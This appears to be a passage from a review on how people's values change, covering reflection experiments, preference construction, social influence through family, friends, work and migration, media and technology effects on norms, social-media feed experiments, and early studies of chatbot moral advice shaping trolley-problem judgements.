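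Russo and colleagues describe the change as an increase in importance, but in their own summary Maio and Olson say only that the values changed. If reflection always raised self-transcendence, it might be revealing a commitment people already had, but if ratings moved in whichever direction the first few reasons happened to favour, people were partly making up their minds as they wrote. A third experiment gives some support to the second interpretation. After students analysed their reasons, their ratings predicted their related attitudes less well than before, though only among those who habitually adjust their behaviour to the situation.

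Thinking about a value can also protect it. In *The vulnerability of values to attack*, Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003) had students work out arguments about equality and then read an essay attacking it. The essay persuaded them less than it persuaded students who had not prepared. So people who have never examined a value are easier to sway in either direction, and examining it for the first time may make them harder to sway later.

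Even simple questions about values can have an effect. In one experiment in the Russo review, people rated how much pleasure they would feel if they achieved each of their values. They then rated the values as more important, but three months later the increase remained only for protecting the environment, social justice and social order. In a study described in *Value Reflection* (Lee and Law, 2023), a researcher asked people about their views and values before and after a documentary on climate change. Two weeks later, those who had reflected more deeply reported more changes in behaviour, such as buying less meat. However, the changes were self-reported, and researchers cannot randomly assign people to reflect deeply, so those who did may have cared more about the climate to begin with. A chatbot can ask the same kinds of question far more often than a researcher can.

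### A 30-minute intervention

In *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others*, Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014) combined several of these mechanisms in one session to make people value benevolence more. They ran three experiments with 142 undergraduates in all. As Russo and colleagues describe the session, students first read scientific evidence that concern for others is good for people and more common than most people think. They then went through a checklist of everyday helpful acts, such as making a suggestion to a friend, meant to show them that they already behaved benevolently. Next, they wrote about a time they had helped someone. Last, they wrote an essay to convince a panel of reviewers that benevolence is important, on the theory that people are good at persuading themselves. A control group did similar exercises on the idea that personality is flexible.

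The intervention made benevolence more important to students in the United States. Arieli and colleagues repeated the result in Israel, where students also became more willing to volunteer. In the third experiment, they measured values before the session and four weeks later, and the increase had lasted. Russo and colleagues estimated the effect at d = 0.53 soon after the session and 0.43 after four weeks.

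Those two figures come from different students, so they don't show a slow decline. With 29 students in each group, the four-week figure is also imprecise, and the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to very large. Some students may have guessed that the researchers wanted benevolence to rise, though this is less of a worry after four weeks than it would be after a few minutes.

Arieli and colleagues conclude that values can change without false feedback or information about what other people do. They are right about false feedback, and not using it makes their method more honest than the one at Cardiff. The claim about other people is less clear because the opening exercise, as Russo and colleagues describe it, included the percentage of people who take part in activities that benefit others. Still, this is the best evidence in the review that the effects of a short intervention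 can last beyond the day. The intervention involved everything that should help according to the model, including effort, memories from the student's own life and arguments in her own words.

### Preferences that people assemble when asked

These experiments rest on the assumption that a person has a value rating in her head and that the experimenter changes it. Decision researchers have long doubted the equivalent assumption about preferences. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued that people often have no stored ranking to look up and instead form a preference when asked for it, so the preference depends partly on how they are asked. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) summarise the evidence that people's answers vary with whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. People also view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients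 survive than when they hear how many die, although the numbers are equivalent.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's best-known demonstration, from 1971, is the *preference reversal*. Here is one with invented figures.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings | Choice | Lowest selling price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | £5 | £4 | Prefers this one | £3.75 |
| B | 10% | £40 | £4 | | £6.00 |

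A woman choosing between two gambles, A and B, picks A, which will probably win her something. But when she has to name the lowest price at which she would sell each gamble, she says £3.75 for A and £6 for B. She couldn't do both if she had one fixed ranking of the gambles. If she owned B, she would swap it for A and then sell A for £3.75, even though she had refused to sell B for less than £6.

The usual explanation is that a question about price draws her attention to the money, so she starts from the £40 prize and adjusts downwards, but not far enough. When she chooses, she gives more attention to the chance of winning. It is hard to say which answer gives her real preference.

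### Whether choosing changes what people like

If people assemble preferences as they go, choosing might itself change those preferences. In the classic experiment, published by the psychologist Jack Brehm in 1956, women rated household appliances, chose one of two as a gift, and then rated them all again. Their ratings rose for the appliance they had chosen and fell for the one they had rejected. Many psychologists explained this by *cognitive dissonance*. In their account, giving up something good is uncomfortable, and thinking less of the rejected appliance relieves the discomfort.

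More than fifty years later, M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that this design would produce such a result even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose 100 people each rate two kettles 5 out of 8, but their ratings are imprecise. Half of them actually like the red kettle a little better, at 5.5 against 4.5 for the blue one, and the other half feel the opposite. Everyone chooses the kettle they like better. When they rate the kettles again and the errors average out, the chosen kettle scores 5.5 and the rejected one 4.5. This one-point gap appears even though nobody's feelings about either kettle have changed, because the choices revealed which kettle each person already preferred.

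To correct for this, researchers can have a second group rate the items twice before choosing, then sort the ratings by what each person later chose. Choosing can't have caused any gap between the two ratings, because both came before the choice. Chen and Risen found a gap in this group too, so at least part of the classic effect was not caused by choosing.

Another solution is to have people make choices that can't reflect what they already like. Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to choose between holiday destinations that they believed were flashing up too fast to see, when in fact the screen showed no destinations. Participants later gave higher ratings to the places they thought they had chosen, but not to places a computer had picked for them. Enisman and colleagues pooled the corrected experiments in 2021 and also concluded that choosing changes preferences to some extent. According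 to Kanwal and Tran, this happens most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain.

### From kettles to values

That condition limits how far the findings about goods apply to values. Few people have strong feelings about two similar kettles, while most have known for years that they care about their family. An experimenter who reverses a preference between gambles has changed only a weak preference. Kanwal and Tran treat values as a separate layer of preference that is more persistent than wants or practical goals.

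A person can be certain that both equality and freedom matter without ever having worked out how much of one she would give up for the other. Howes and Gifford tested something close to this in an experiment that Russo and colleagues review. Participants read about a conflict between protecting the environment and making money, and rated both values as the circumstances of the case varied. Their ratings changed with the circumstances, except among people who considered the two values equally important. This suggests that people construct value priorities for the case in front of them, even if, as the Dutch panel's results imply, they also have a fairly stable underlying hierarchy.

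It is harder to say whether a choice between values changes the values themselves. The woman who moved for the job gave up something much more important than a kettle, so she has a stronger motive to decide that her career deserved it. But she also thought hard about the decision, and her values were probably less open to revision than a liking for an appliance. The corrected experiments can't settle this, because no one can have people choose blindly between a job and a partner, and a choice that large also changes a person's colleagues, daily routine and rewards. If she values achievement more a year later, the decision or the new life that followed may have changed her, or she may already have cared about achievement more than she realised.

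## How other people shape values

A year after moving to the other city, the woman at the sales firm may value achievement about as much as her colleagues do. They may have influenced her, but she may also have applied there because she was already ambitious, the firm may have hired her for her ambition, and people who cared less about achievement may have left before she arrived. The organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider called these last three processes attraction, selection and attrition. Together they can make everyone in an office alike even if no one there has influenced anyone else.

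Psychologists use *socialisation* for the effect of a group on its members' values, and *selection* for all the ways people end up in groups that already suit them. Researchers can't tell which of the two has happened just from the similarity between people, which is the main difficulty in studying social influence.

### Parents

Children do not choose their parents. For about eighteen years, a child hears what her parents approve of, watches what they do, and is praised or blamed accordingly. Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow proposed in 1994 that parents' values are passed on in two steps. The child has to perceive her parents' position correctly, and then she has to accept it.

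Researchers usually measure how closely children's values match their parents' by questioning each separately and correlating their answers. M. Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi did this in 1965 with a national sample of 1,669 American high school seniors. The correlation was 0.47 for political party but only 0.12 for cynicism about politics. Grusec and Goodnow's first step, perceiving the parent's view accurately, may explain the gap, since children can easily tell which party their parents vote for but may never learn how cynical they are.

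A high correlation between parents' and children's values wouldn't show that the parents taught those values. Families also share genes, a neighbourhood and an income, and Bardi and Goodwin list temperament, culture and socialisation among the probable sources of values. Twins help to separate genes from upbringing because identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half. Peter Hatemi and colleagues reported in 2009 that until about the age of 20, identical twins were no more alike in their political attitudes than fraternal twins, which suggests that family resemblance at that age comes from the shared environment. Among adults who had left home, fraternal twins were clearly less alike than identical ones. Parents' influence on these attitudes therefore seems strong while children live at home and seems to fade, at least partly, after they leave.

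### Friends

Values change a good deal in adolescence. Russo and colleagues describe a study of Israeli adolescents who gave more importance to openness and self-enhancement, and less to conservation and self-transcendence, as they grew older. Friends may contribute to this change, but so may puberty and school.

Suppose half the pupils in a school rate the importance of achievement as 5 and the other half rate it as 3. If they made friends at random, about half of all friendships would be between pupils with the same rating. If they made friends through shared interests, the figure might be 80%, and a researcher who surveyed them only after they had become friends could mistake this similarity for the influence of friends on each other. To tell the difference, she would have to survey the pupils before they became friends.

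Denise Kandel's 1978 study of American high-school pupils examined how much friends were alike because they had chosen similar people (selection) and how much because they had changed each other (influence). She surveyed pupils near the beginning and end of a school year and compared friendships that formed, lasted or ended in between. Pupils who later became friends were already unusually alike, and those who stayed friends became more so. Kandel judged that selection and influence contributed about equally, so treating all the similarity in a single survey as influence would have made friends look about twice as influential as they were. Her questions covered marijuana use, minor delinquency, educational plans and politics, some of which are only loosely related to values.

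Two friends can also change together because they have the same teacher. Random assignment rules out selection, but it is rarely possible. A 2006 study by Johanne Boisjoly and colleagues used random room assignments at a large American university. White students whose first-year roommate was black were later more likely to support affirmative action than those with a white roommate. The students hadn't chosen their roommates, so the difference must be an effect of living with them. It may have come from the roommate's opinions, from meeting the roommate's friends or simply from sharing a room. The samples were also small.

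### Joining an occupation

Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues (2014), in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, tried to separate selection from socialisation among adults. They compared newcomers' values soon after arrival with other people's, then measured the newcomers' values again later. A difference at arrival points to selection, while a later shift further towards the values that suit the setting points to socialisation.

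The first newcomers studied were recruits to an English police force. By the second week of training, the recruits had sworn an oath and received uniforms but had not yet worked with serving officers. They already gave more importance to conformity and power, and less to self-direction, than 912 British people of similar ages. By the ninth month, they had spent time in prisons and carried out some police duties. The 39 recruits who answered both times showed no reliable change in any of the three values.

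A sample of 39 is large enough to detect a medium-sized change but could easily miss a small one. The difference at arrival is also less certain than it looks, because the recruits and the comparison group answered different questionnaires, and the researchers had to convert the scores to a common scale.

The second study avoids that problem. The researchers gave the same questionnaire to 131 psychology students and 65 business students at the start of their first, second and third years. At the start of the first year, the psychology students already valued benevolence and universalism more than the business students did, and power less. Neither group changed reliably on these three values over the two years. To check whether the first weeks of term had already influenced the students, the researchers also surveyed 107 prospective students 8 to 11 months before their courses were due to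 start. They found the same differences, including a gap of 1.29 points for power on a nine-point scale.

Some students' values changed in line with their career plans. Psychology students who were considering a career in management by their third year valued power more than in their first year, and those considering a high-paying career valued benevolence less. Business students who were more confident about a high-paying career had come to value power more since their second year. But the students may have made these plans because their values had already begun to change.

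A group that attracts people who already share its values has little to change in them. The police and student results are therefore a poor guide to settings that people don't choose, such as conscription or compulsory schooling, and Bardi and colleagues call for studies of such settings. The studies also covered only nine months or two years, which is short compared with a career.

### Moving to another country

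The third study was about migration, which changes more of a person's life than a new job does. The researchers surveyed 151 Polish migrants within three months of their arrival in Britain, and twice more at nine-month intervals. They based their predictions on eight values that differed between Britain and Poland. On six of these, the newcomers already differed from people in Poland, in each case toward British values.

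The migrants' values then became more like those of British people. Whether a person was a migrant or British accounted for about 31% of the variation in values at first and 16% eighteen months later. (The paper labels these figures d, but they work out as partial eta squared, which measures a share of variation.) Only two of the ten values changed reliably on their own, and the centred scores for those two make the result less clear.

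| Value | People in Poland | Migrants, 0–3 months after arrival | Migrants, 18 months later | People in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Power | −0.67 | −1.39 | −1.08 | −0.93 |

The migrants' self-direction rose past the British average, so they ended up further from it than they began. The importance they placed on power rose towards both the British and Polish averages. People who have just emigrated may simply care unusually little about status, and become more typical as they settle. The fact that the overall gap narrowed is better evidence of socialisation than the change in either value alone, but it would be more convincing with a test of whether the migrants had also moved closer to people in Poland.

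The differences at arrival also cast doubt on a simpler method. Rudnev (2013) used European Social Survey data to measure how much migrants' values depend on their country of birth and how much on their country of residence, and found that their values matched the country of residence more closely. This isn't good evidence of change in adulthood if migrants choose countries that already suit them, as the Poles seem to have done.

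The most direct way to test whether migration changes people's values is to measure them before and after the move. In the INPRES project, Finnish researchers questioned 145 Ingrian Finns, members of a Finnish minority in Russia, before they moved to Finland and again about 19 months later. On average, universalism and security became more important to them, and power and achievement less. Bardi and colleagues doubt that the migrants came to value security more through socialisation, because Finns don't rate it especially highly. They suggest that the migrants valued it more because they felt less secure.

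The averages also hide how differently the migrants changed. Any two migrants' patterns of change shared only 2% of their variance (a correlation of about 0.14). So although power became less important to the group, we can infer little from this about any particular migrant. Some of the change may also have happened before the pre-move measurement, because the project recruited people from Finnish courses they took to prepare for the move.

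Pop and David (2026) combined 35 studies in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* and estimated the change after emigration at about 0.2 standard deviations for three of the four groups of values, using three or four samples for each. Their estimates for the passage of time alone are larger, from 0.28 to 0.46 for the same three groups, but these figures don't show that migration slows change. The estimates for time are positive for all four groups, and opposite values can't all gain relative importance at once, so the estimates seem to measure the amount of change without its direction. Chance fluctuations would push such an average above zero even if nobody's values had changed.

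### How long conformity lasts

In the laboratory, researchers can control who influences whom and rule out selection. They usually show people a group's opinion and see whether those people move towards it. But people may go along with the group only while it is watching.

Huang, Kendrick and Yu (2014), in *Conformity to the opinions of other people lasts for no more than 3 days*, tested whether this conformity outlasts the session. Chinese students rated the attractiveness of 280 photographed faces from 1 to 8, and after each rating saw what was supposedly the average from 200 other students. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days*, that average matched the student's own rating a quarter of the time and was otherwise one to three points higher or lower. The students rated the faces again after one day,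 three days, seven days or three months.

After one day and after three, the students' ratings of the faces had moved towards the supposed average, but after seven days the researchers found no sign of this. They conclude that the students' private opinions changed, but only briefly. A student who gives a face an unusually high rating will probably rate it lower next time anyway, which can look like conformity to a lower average. Yu says the study controlled for this.

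Three days is unlikely to be a general limit on how long such influence lasts. A still point of light in a dark room seems to move, and people who estimate the distance together settle on a shared figure. In 1954, John Rohrer and colleagues reported that participants who made these estimates alone a year later still gave answers close to their old group's. When a student sees a photograph again, her own taste brings her back to roughly where she started, but the people in the dark room had no such baseline. Most adults do have one for their values, so the photograph study is probably the better guide to how a single exposure affects them. The dark-room study may be closer to what happens when someone faces a moral question she has never considered.

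In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use the three-day result as a benchmark for human influence. They found an effect two weeks after people talked to a chatbot, and suggest that AI influence may last longer than human influence. But their participants had a discussion, while the students in China saw only a number. A test of the claim would compare people who talked to the chatbot with people who had the same discussion with another person.

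### The Bennington women

The best-known case of lasting social influence comes from Bennington College, then a new women's college in Vermont, where the social psychologist Theodore Newcomb taught in the 1930s. Most students came from wealthy, conservative families, and most of their teachers supported Roosevelt's New Deal. In 1936, 62% of first-year students preferred the Republican candidate for president, Alf Landon, as did 66% of students' parents. Support for Landon was 43% among second-year students and 15% among third- and fourth-year students.

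Selection can't easily explain this, because the first-year students arrived with their parents' politics. Newcomb also followed individual students through college and saw them become less conservative, so the shift didn't come only from conservative students dropping out. National events can't account for all of it either, because students at Williams and Skidmore, two other colleges in the region, changed less.

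When Newcomb and his colleagues traced the women around 1960, about 60% had preferred Kennedy to Nixon, far more than he would have expected of women from their background. Duane Alwin, Ronald Cohen and Newcomb later reported that in 1984 the women favoured the Democrats by about three to one, while other college-educated women of their age favoured the Republicans by about the same margin. Newcomb thought the women had kept the views they formed under one group's influence partly because they then chose husbands and friends who shared them.

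These findings concern politics, and Newcomb did not measure values in Schwartz's sense. But the college had almost everything the experiment with photographs lacked. The students lived among the same people for four years on a small, isolated campus, so they met the same views *repeatedly*. Their teachers, whom many *trusted*, had some *control over what students noticed* because they decided which events students read about and discussed. Liberal views also brought a *reward*, prestige. When Newcomb asked students which classmates should represent the college, they tended to name less conservative ones. Many students *identified* with the college community, while those who stayed conservative were more often close to their families or on the edge of campus life.

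Newcomb's study can't show which of these mattered most, because the students experienced them together. Bardi and colleagues cite a study by Cable and Parsons that followed new employees through their first two years in a job. The employees' work-related attributes, such as attention to detail, came to match the organisation's more closely if colleagues supported them and if they knew what it took to get promoted. This is some evidence that trust and reward matter, though employees who already fit in may also attract more support.

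Trust and identification usually take time to develop, and they depend on how one person regards another. But someone can control what people notice without having any relationship with them, as a newspaper editor does with thousands of readers he will never meet.

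## How media and tools shape values

A newspaper editor affects readers mainly by choosing what they see, but media and tools can also shape values in other ways. Television can show people other ways to live. A new tool changes what is easy or hard to do, and so what seems worth wanting. A ranking algorithm, which orders the posts in a social media feed, affects what people notice and what earns them attention. The woman with the job offer might watch a drama about someone who left home for her career, find that a new fast train would let her see her partner every weekend, or open a feed full of other people's promotions.

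Researchers have mostly studied the influence of media and tools by measuring behaviour and attitudes, either of which can change while values stay the same. They have rarely used values questionnaires.

### Small families on television

Brazil's total fertility rate fell from 6.3 children per woman in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000. The government had no policy of limiting births and for a time banned advertisements for contraceptives. Over the same decades, most of the country began watching the evening soap operas, or *novelas*, of a single network, Rede Globo. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) examined 115 of these novelas and found that 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one. The families were small partly because a plot about four or five families has no room for large ones.

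The network's signal spread gradually, reaching 4 of 3,659 areas in 1970, about 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. La Ferrara and colleagues compared the change in births after the signal reached an area with the change over the same years in areas still without it. This method works only if births in both sets of areas would otherwise have followed *parallel trends*. There was reason to doubt this because Globo reached the most developed areas first. But births did not start to fall until after the signal arrived, and a signal in a neighbouring area had no effect on births.

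Globo's arrival lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5% of the average, according to published figures quoted in *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist. This is about the same as the effect of 1.6 more years of schooling, and it would explain about 7% of the national decline in fertility. The signal made no clear difference to births among women under 25, so it seems to have led women to stop having children sooner rather than to start later.

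The novelas themselves probably contributed to Globo's effect on births. A second network, which showed imported programmes, had no significant effect. Globo's effect was strongest among women close in age to that year's heroines. Parents also named children after characters. In areas that received Globo, the chance that the 20 most popular baby names included the name of a main character from that year's novelas was 33%, against 8.5% elsewhere.

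It is less clear what the viewers learned. La Ferrara and colleagues describe a study in which women used pictures to portray television families as small, rich and happy, and ordinary families as poor and unhappy, with more children. A viewer could have concluded that small families do better and still cared as much about family life as before. The census didn't record attitudes, so it can't show whether this happened.

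### Cable television in India

In *The Power of TV* (2009), Robert Jensen and Emily Oster measured attitudes with a survey that followed 2,700 households in 180 Indian villages from 2001 to 2003. During that time, 21 of the villages got cable television. In the year cable arrived, women became less tolerant of husbands beating their wives and less likely to prefer a son as their next child. They also reported more autonomy, for example over going to the market, and had fewer children.

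Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reanalysed the data and reproduced most of these results, but found that the one on beating was fragile. Women had said whether it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife in each of six situations, and cable made no reliable difference to three of the answers. Jensen and Oster had also misdescribed one of the items that did change. They presented it as a question about a wife whose family fails to hand over expected money or jewellery, but the interviewers had asked about a wife who misuses household money. Leaving that item out cut the estimated effect by a third. The share of women who rejected beating in every situation did not change. The result on autonomy was more robust, though it too depended on which questions were used to measure autonomy.

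Women's responses also differed greatly by education, which the averages don't show. Those with no education, 54% of the sample, hardly changed. In Brazil, by contrast, Globo had more effect on less educated households, possibly because the novelas used everyday language and familiar settings, while cable in India brought a mixture of programmes not designed for villagers. But the Indian results may be too unreliable to need an explanation. Only 21 villages changed status, and Iversen and Palmer-Jones calculate that a study of this size would usually miss effects as small as those reported, so the ones it does detect are more likely to be flukes. They also find it suspicious that such deep-rooted attitudes changed within a year, which could mean that something else changed in those villages at the same time.

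Findings from natural experiments are often disputed in this way. Kearney and Levine concluded that the American reality series *16 and Pregnant* reduced teenage births. Critics reproduced their numbers but disputed the assumption of parallel trends, and Kearney and Levine had to defend the result.

Random assignment avoids the problem. Elizabeth Levy Paluck randomly assigned Rwandan communities to listen for a year to a radio soap opera about either reconciliation or health. She reported in 2009 that the reconciliation programme did little to change listeners' personal beliefs, but did change their views of what other people considered acceptable and some of their behaviour. The Brazilian and Indian results could have the same explanation, because a woman who thinks her neighbours now accept small families may have fewer children without changing her own values.

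### When a tool changes what is worth wanting

Tools can change people's moral views even if, like washing machines and contraceptives, they weren't designed to tell stories. Several philosophers, most of them working in the Netherlands, have tried to explain how. Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that technologies *mediate* how people see the world and what they can do in it. Obstetric ultrasound, for instance, leads people to see a foetus as a possible patient and makes its parents responsible for decisions that earlier parents never faced. Tsjalling Swierstra uses the term *techno-moral change* for the way technology and morality alter each other. Moral rules often rest on assumptions about what is possible or risky, and people start to question a rule when a new technology makes its assumptions false.

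Ibo van de Poel and Olya Kudina follow the philosopher John Dewey in treating values as instruments for dealing with problems. When a technology creates a situation that existing values don't fit, people may apply those values in new ways, revise them or come up with new ones. Philip Nickel focuses on *moral uncertainty*. In his view, a technology disrupts morality when it leaves people unsure what they owe each other, which gives them a reason to look for new norms.

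The contraceptive pill, which American regulators approved in 1960, shows how these accounts fit together. Suppose that in 1950 a couple teach their daughter that sex before marriage is wrong. A pregnancy could end her education or force her into a marriage, so the rule has an obvious purpose. Once she can get the pill, the rule loses much of that purpose, as Swierstra would expect, and her parents need another reason for it. She can also choose whether to become pregnant, so other people may now hold her responsible if she does, which is the kind of shift Verbeek describes. Her doctor does not know whether prescribing the pill to an unmarried woman is good medicine or encourages immorality, which is the kind of uncertainty Nickel describes. As people settle such questions, a value they already held may acquire a new meaning, as when "being responsible" comes to mean using contraception rather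 than waiting until marriage.

Economists have offered a version of this account based on costs and benefits. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Jeremy Greenwood and Nezih Guner argued in 2014 that parents and churches stigmatised premarital sex because pregnancy was costly, and put less effort into doing so as contraception improved. In this version, the norm changes partly because the next generation never learns the old one.

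Attitudes to premarital sex changed quickly. About two-thirds of Americans told Gallup in 1969 that sex before marriage was wrong, and about half said so in 1973. Generational replacement can't work that fast, so many adults must have changed their answers. But the contraceptive pill was only one of many things that changed in the 1960s, and behaviour had begun to change earlier. In Alfred Kinsey's 1953 report, about half of the married women in the sample said they had had sex before marriage.

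The pill may therefore have been only an *occasion* for the change, meaning that people had already come to favour the new norm and the pill let them act on it or gave them something to argue about. It would be a *cause* if the values would not have changed without it, or would have changed much later.

The best way to tell whether a technology changed people's values is to compare places that got it at different times for reasons unrelated to those values, and to survey people before and after. American states gave young unmarried women legal access to the contraceptive pill at different times. In 2002, Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz reported that where access came earlier, women with college degrees married later and more women trained for professions such as law and medicine. In 2017, Caitlin Myers concluded that legal abortion, rather than the pill, had allowed large numbers of women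 to delay marriage and motherhood. Both studies measured behaviour rather than values. Japan did not approve the low-dose pill until 1999, yet in surveys by the broadcaster NHK, the share of people who thought couples should wait until marriage to have sex fell by about half between 1973 and 1998. So the pill wasn't necessary for such a change, though condoms and legal abortion were available in Japan and may have had the same effect.

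Another way to test whether a tool has changed people's values is to see whether they keep the new values after losing access to it. When Romania banned most abortions in 1966, its birth rate almost doubled within a year. The ban caused this rise, rather than a sudden desire for more children, so behaviour can be a very misleading guide to values. People whose values have changed should also apply the new ones to matters where the tool makes no difference. For example, if contraception has led someone to accept sex for its own sake, they should also become more tolerant of gay couples, who don't need contraception.

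### What a feed puts first

Researchers can switch feed algorithms on or off for randomly chosen users, which they cannot do with the contraceptive pill. Most platforms rank posts by how likely a user is to click, watch or reply, which may also reward the system for changing what users want. To measure what its algorithm promoted, Twitter kept nearly 2 million active accounts on a feed that showed the newest posts first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) found that the algorithm amplified politicians of the mainstream right more than those of the mainstream left in six of seven countries. The study did not measure whether this changed users' views.

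Feeds also reward users for what they post. William Brady and colleagues reported in 2021 that Twitter users who got more likes and shares for expressing moral outrage expressed more of it later. They may have become angrier or just learned what their audience liked.

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta changed the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. One experiment replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for three months, and others removed reshared posts or reduced posts from sources that shared the user's politics. The changes substantially altered what people saw but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes, including *affective polarization*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures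 against misinformation at the time, so the ordinary feed may have been less harmful than usual.

Unlike the Meta experiments, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) examined what happened when people started using a feed algorithm as well as when they stopped. In the summer of 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let its users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one or the other for about seven weeks, regardless of which they had been using before.

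| Outcome | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
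| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm made people's views more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. The average person who switched would therefore be more conservative than about 55% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. After seven weeks, those who had switched gave much the same answers as people who had been using the algorithm all along. Switching back to the chronological feed had no significant effect. Gauthier and colleagues explain this partly by the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed people posts by conservative activists, and some followed these accounts and kept seeing their posts after the algorithm was off. In the American panels, friends at church sustained a new habit in much the same way.

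The explanation is plausible but not proven. The researchers did not choose which feed people were using at the start. Most of the 24% who used the chronological feed had turned down the default, and such people may respond to the algorithm differently from others. Participants also answered the final survey while still on their assigned feed, so the study doesn't show how long their new opinions would have lasted if they had switched back.

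Neither switch changed affective polarization or which party people identified with. The University of St. Gallen suggests in its summary of the study that opinions on current issues may be easier to change than political identities, which might take much longer than seven weeks to change. Values should change at least as slowly as political identities.

### Reranking the same posts

Other researchers have left the algorithm on and used a browser extension to rearrange what it delivers. Piccardi and colleagues, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), moved posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms up or down the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 0-to-100 "feeling thermometer", and those who saw more felt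 colder by a similar amount.

The largest experiment of this type ran for six months around the 2024 election. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another added news from credible sources across the political spectrum. Together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees, because people felt slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues compare this with the gap's average growth in the United States of 0.6 degrees a year, so the reduction offsets about two and a half years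 of growth.

That comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is. A shift of 0.027 standard deviations would put the average treated person above only 51% of the comparison group. The study had ten main outcomes, and it found no effect on empathy with opponents, support for political violence or knowledge of the news. With so many outcomes, one could easily reach statistical significance by luck. The effect is more likely to be real because all five alternatives moved polarization in the same direction and the result is close to those of two earlier field experiments. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while people do most of their scrolling on phones. If a platform changed the feed for everyone, politicians and journalists might also start to post differently, which an experiment on scattered individuals can't detect.

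These experiments contradict each other less than they seem to. In both the Meta and X experiments, turning the algorithm off had little effect, at least within a few months. Switching to a chronological feed also changes many things at once. On Facebook it brought more political and untrustworthy content but less incivility, so its effects on users may have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the amount of hostility between parties in the feed, and measured the feeling it was most likely to affect. The effects that the X experiment did find were on questions about current events, where a few weeks of different posts can change what a person knows or believes without changing their deeper values.

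### What a conversation adds

Conversational AI can take part in all three processes. If the woman with the job offer asks a chatbot about it, the answer may describe how such a move tends to work out. Getting advice once took her an evening with a friend, but she can ask a chatbot at midnight. The points the chatbot lists first will also affect which ones she thinks about. Unlike a soap opera, a chatbot can reply when she objects that her mother is ill and needs her nearby. It can also remember the objection the following week, if it stores past conversations, and adapt its advice to her alone. A feed adapts to its user too, but it mostly chooses among things that other people have already written.

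Privacy may weaken an AI system's influence on what people believe others accept. People in Rwanda listened to a radio drama with their neighbours, and most of Brazil watched the same novela at eight o'clock, so audiences could guess that others had heard or seen the same thing. Someone talking privately with an AI system has no such reason to think the conversation reflects what people around them accept.

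The influence of chatbots on values is harder to study than that of television. La Ferrara and colleagues could list the content of 115 novelas, which was the same for every viewer, whereas every conversation with a chatbot is different and few researchers can read them. Globo's signal also took more than twenty years to spread across Brazil, so areas that had it could be compared with areas that didn't yet. Chatbots became available to most of the world's internet users within months, so researchers who want a comparison group usually have to create one by random assignment.

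## Experiments on conversations with AI about moral choices

The first experiments of this kind tested a single piece of advice rather than a conversation. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT several times in December 2022 whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. The questions differed only in wording, but some answers favoured the sacrifice and others opposed it. Each participant then read one of these answers and gave a judgement on the trolley problem. In the bridge version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people say that pushing him is wrong.

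Among participants who had read advice in favour of the sacrifice, 63% thought it right to push the stranger, compared with 25% of those who had read advice against it. When the researchers attributed the same text to an unnamed moral advisor, the figures were 72% and 17%, so knowing that the advice came from a chatbot did little to reduce its influence. Eighty per cent of participants said they would have judged the same way without the advice. But the judgements they said they would have made also depended on which advice they had read, so many of them must have been wrong.

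The analysis covers only 767 of the 1,851 participants, because the researchers excluded everyone who could not afterwards identify both the advisor and the advice. People who remember advice may also be more likely to follow it, so the exclusions may have biased the result. Each person gave only one judgement, minutes after reading, so the study can't show whether any change in moral views lasted.

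In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) repeated the bridge experiment with 1,269 people and found a similar gap, 70% against 27%. When they gave some participants the recommendation without any argument, the gap was no smaller, at 77% against 23%. They suggest that people in a moral dilemma welcome any advice that gets them out of it and find reasons for their choice afterwards. If so, the advice changed people's verdicts without changing how much weight they give to saving lives or to not killing.

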